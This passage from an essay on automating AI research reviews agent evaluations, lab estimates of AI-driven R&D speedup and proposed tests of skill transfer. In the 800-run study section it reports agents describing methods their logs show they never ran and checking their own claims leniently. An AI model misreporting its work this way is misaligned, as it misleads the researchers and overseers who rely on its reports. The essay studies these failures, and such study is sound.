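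### A diagnosis of 800 runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, from August 2026, covers more projects in less depth. It tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks based on published science. In 70 of the tasks, the agent had no signal of whether it was getting closer to an answer. The other 30 had a metric or a human record to beat. Each run went from forming an idea to reviewing the finished report.

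Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, which an AI judge then used to label all 800 runs. The judge could open the agents' code, data and logs. On 50 runs, its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75), while a model that saw only the transcript agreed less (0.53). The difference matters for anyone who wants to reward reports, because many failures can't be detected from the report alone. For instance, an agent may describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

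The study's main conclusion is that agents lack a "metacognitive loop". They don't reliably check their claims against their results, revise claims that fail, or ask whether the approach was sound. This matches the poor backtracking in the shadow evaluations and the lenient self-checking in *Into the Unknown*. But the experts found failures of judgment harder to label consistently than problems such as a contradiction between code and report.

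The study also attributes the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, but its evidence for this is thin. Each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight models used the same one, Claude Code. The study can't show whether having a metric prevents such failures either, because the 70 open-ended tasks and the 30 tasks with a target also differ in field and in the kind of contribution they require. The researchers therefore report the two groups separately.

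### When the research is to improve a number

There is a good case against treating open-ended projects as the real test. Some machine-learning research consists of improving a metric, and an environment with an automatic test is very close to that kind of research. Nobody has to judge whether reaching a lower loss in less time is worthwhile. Muon, for example, became known in 2024 through record times on the NanoGPT speedrun.

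Agents have done well on some proxy tasks. Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts with 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track, according to Build Fast with AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap that the experiment measured, and Claude Opus 5 closed 52 to 54%. Kirgis and colleagues list the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) among their examples of success. In this project, agents worked in parallel on an alignment research problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents were scored on the strong model's performance and did better than a limited human comparison.

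Tasks scored by metrics can also leave an agent a lot of freedom. Clark (2026) describes FrontierML in *Import AI 481*, a benchmark of 21 tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent chooses the design, trains or adapts a model and submits a working server. Stronger agents reliably got better results with larger budgets. In 28% of runs, the agent trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

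But a metric doesn't make invention easy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is a single target, and other inventions might be easier to match. Still, the agents fell far short even with a number to improve, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain their failures on open-ended work.

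### What the laboratories report about their own work

How much this matters depends on the share of AI development that consists of improving known metrics. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share. AI companies have published some figures on what their agents do, but few of them separate improving known metrics from other work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That percentage doesn't show whether Claude was leading searches for a lower loss or deciding which projects to pursue. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own models to judge who led a piece of work, which is harder to determine than who wrote the code.

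*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that without human help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. This failure rate is surprising if agents are good at whatever a program can check, since inference code is easy to test for speed and correct output. Lin and colleagues found something similar in ARE-bench, where designing and executing experiments were among the three hardest of seven stages for every model, although many proxies reward execution.

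The boldest estimate is for Anthropic as a whole. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, so readers can't work out which stages of research became faster.

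A doubling doesn't require agents to be any good at open-ended research. Suppose that agents take over a share s of the work and do it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. If progress is proportional to the work done, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do 60% of the work six times as fast, the speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 2. The other 40% could include every decision about questions, evidence and dead ends. Those decisions would then limit progress, because even infinitely fast agents would raise the speedup only to 2.5. METR's estimate and the rejected papers are therefore compatible. They would conflict only if the speedup grew far beyond what the checkable share of the work allows.

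### Does skill at the checkable parts spread?

Developers who train models on proxies hope that the skills will carry over to the rest of research. Faraday's lead in scientific fields absent from its training and LM2LM's gains on an unseen model family both show transfer, but in each case the new tasks had the same form and kind of score as the training tasks. Models may also learn less from the generated environments than one would expect from their number, since the experts who rated RSI-Forge found that one good idea could exhaust many of them.

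A model can also score high on a proxy and still perform poorly in real projects. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, the version that grades only code. In their own tests on requests from real research sessions, the same model fully passed fewer than 40% of the tasks, while the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 66.2%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. To fully pass a task, a model must meet every requirement, because a researcher who relies on the result needs all of them. Tasks have about 16 requirements on average, and a model that met each with an independent probability of 94% would meet all 16 only 37% of the time.

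Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite, which ranks tasks by how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve rapidly but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new evaluations for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

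It is less clear that the gap is growing. Showing that would take at least two measurements of open-ended work, made in the same way at different times, and the shadow evaluations so far provide one. The results in *Into the Unknown* suggest rapid improvement on at least some of this work. Opus 4.8 met 60.2% of the criteria outside the integrity check and Opus 5.5 met 80.0%, although the agents could see those criteria. The improvement isn't clear evidence of transfer either, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on similar projects.

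The abilities that people call research judgment may also develop at different speeds. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention a claim, from a broader analysis, that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. Both can be true if this taste is mainly the ability to choose which experiment to run next. In TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert at designing experiments for a problem someone else had set.

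### Results that would favor each side

The most direct test of transfer would compare a model with a copy of it trained only on proxies. Both would get the questions of unpublished papers, and each paper's authors would choose the better of the two AI-written results without knowing which model produced it. This would also remove a weakness of the first shadow evaluations, because any prejudice against AI work would apply equally to both results.

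If authors preferred the trained model 70% of the time, a study would need about 47 papers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two attempts per paper at $3,000 each, the model credit would cost about $282,000, excluding GPUs and the authors' days of grading. That is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains leading models. A clear preference for the trained model would support those who expect skills to spread, especially if the model also abandoned failed approaches more readily. If it wrote better code but its papers had the same faults, the result would support their critics.

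Researchers would have to repeat shadow evaluations with each generation of models to find out whether the gap is widening. They would need new papers each time, because the old ones become public, and they would need enough papers to average out differences in difficulty. If scores on automatic benchmarks kept rising for a year while authors still gave marks of 1 or 2 out of 6, that would support Kapoor and colleagues. If the marks rose to 4 or 5, the gap would be closing, either because skills had carried over to open-ended work or because developers had found a way to train on it directly.

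AI companies could provide another kind of evidence by reporting how their researchers divide their time among the seven stages, and how that changes as agents take over more of the work. If agents' skills don't transfer between stages, researchers should spend a growing share of their time choosing questions and judging evidence, and the speedup should level off.
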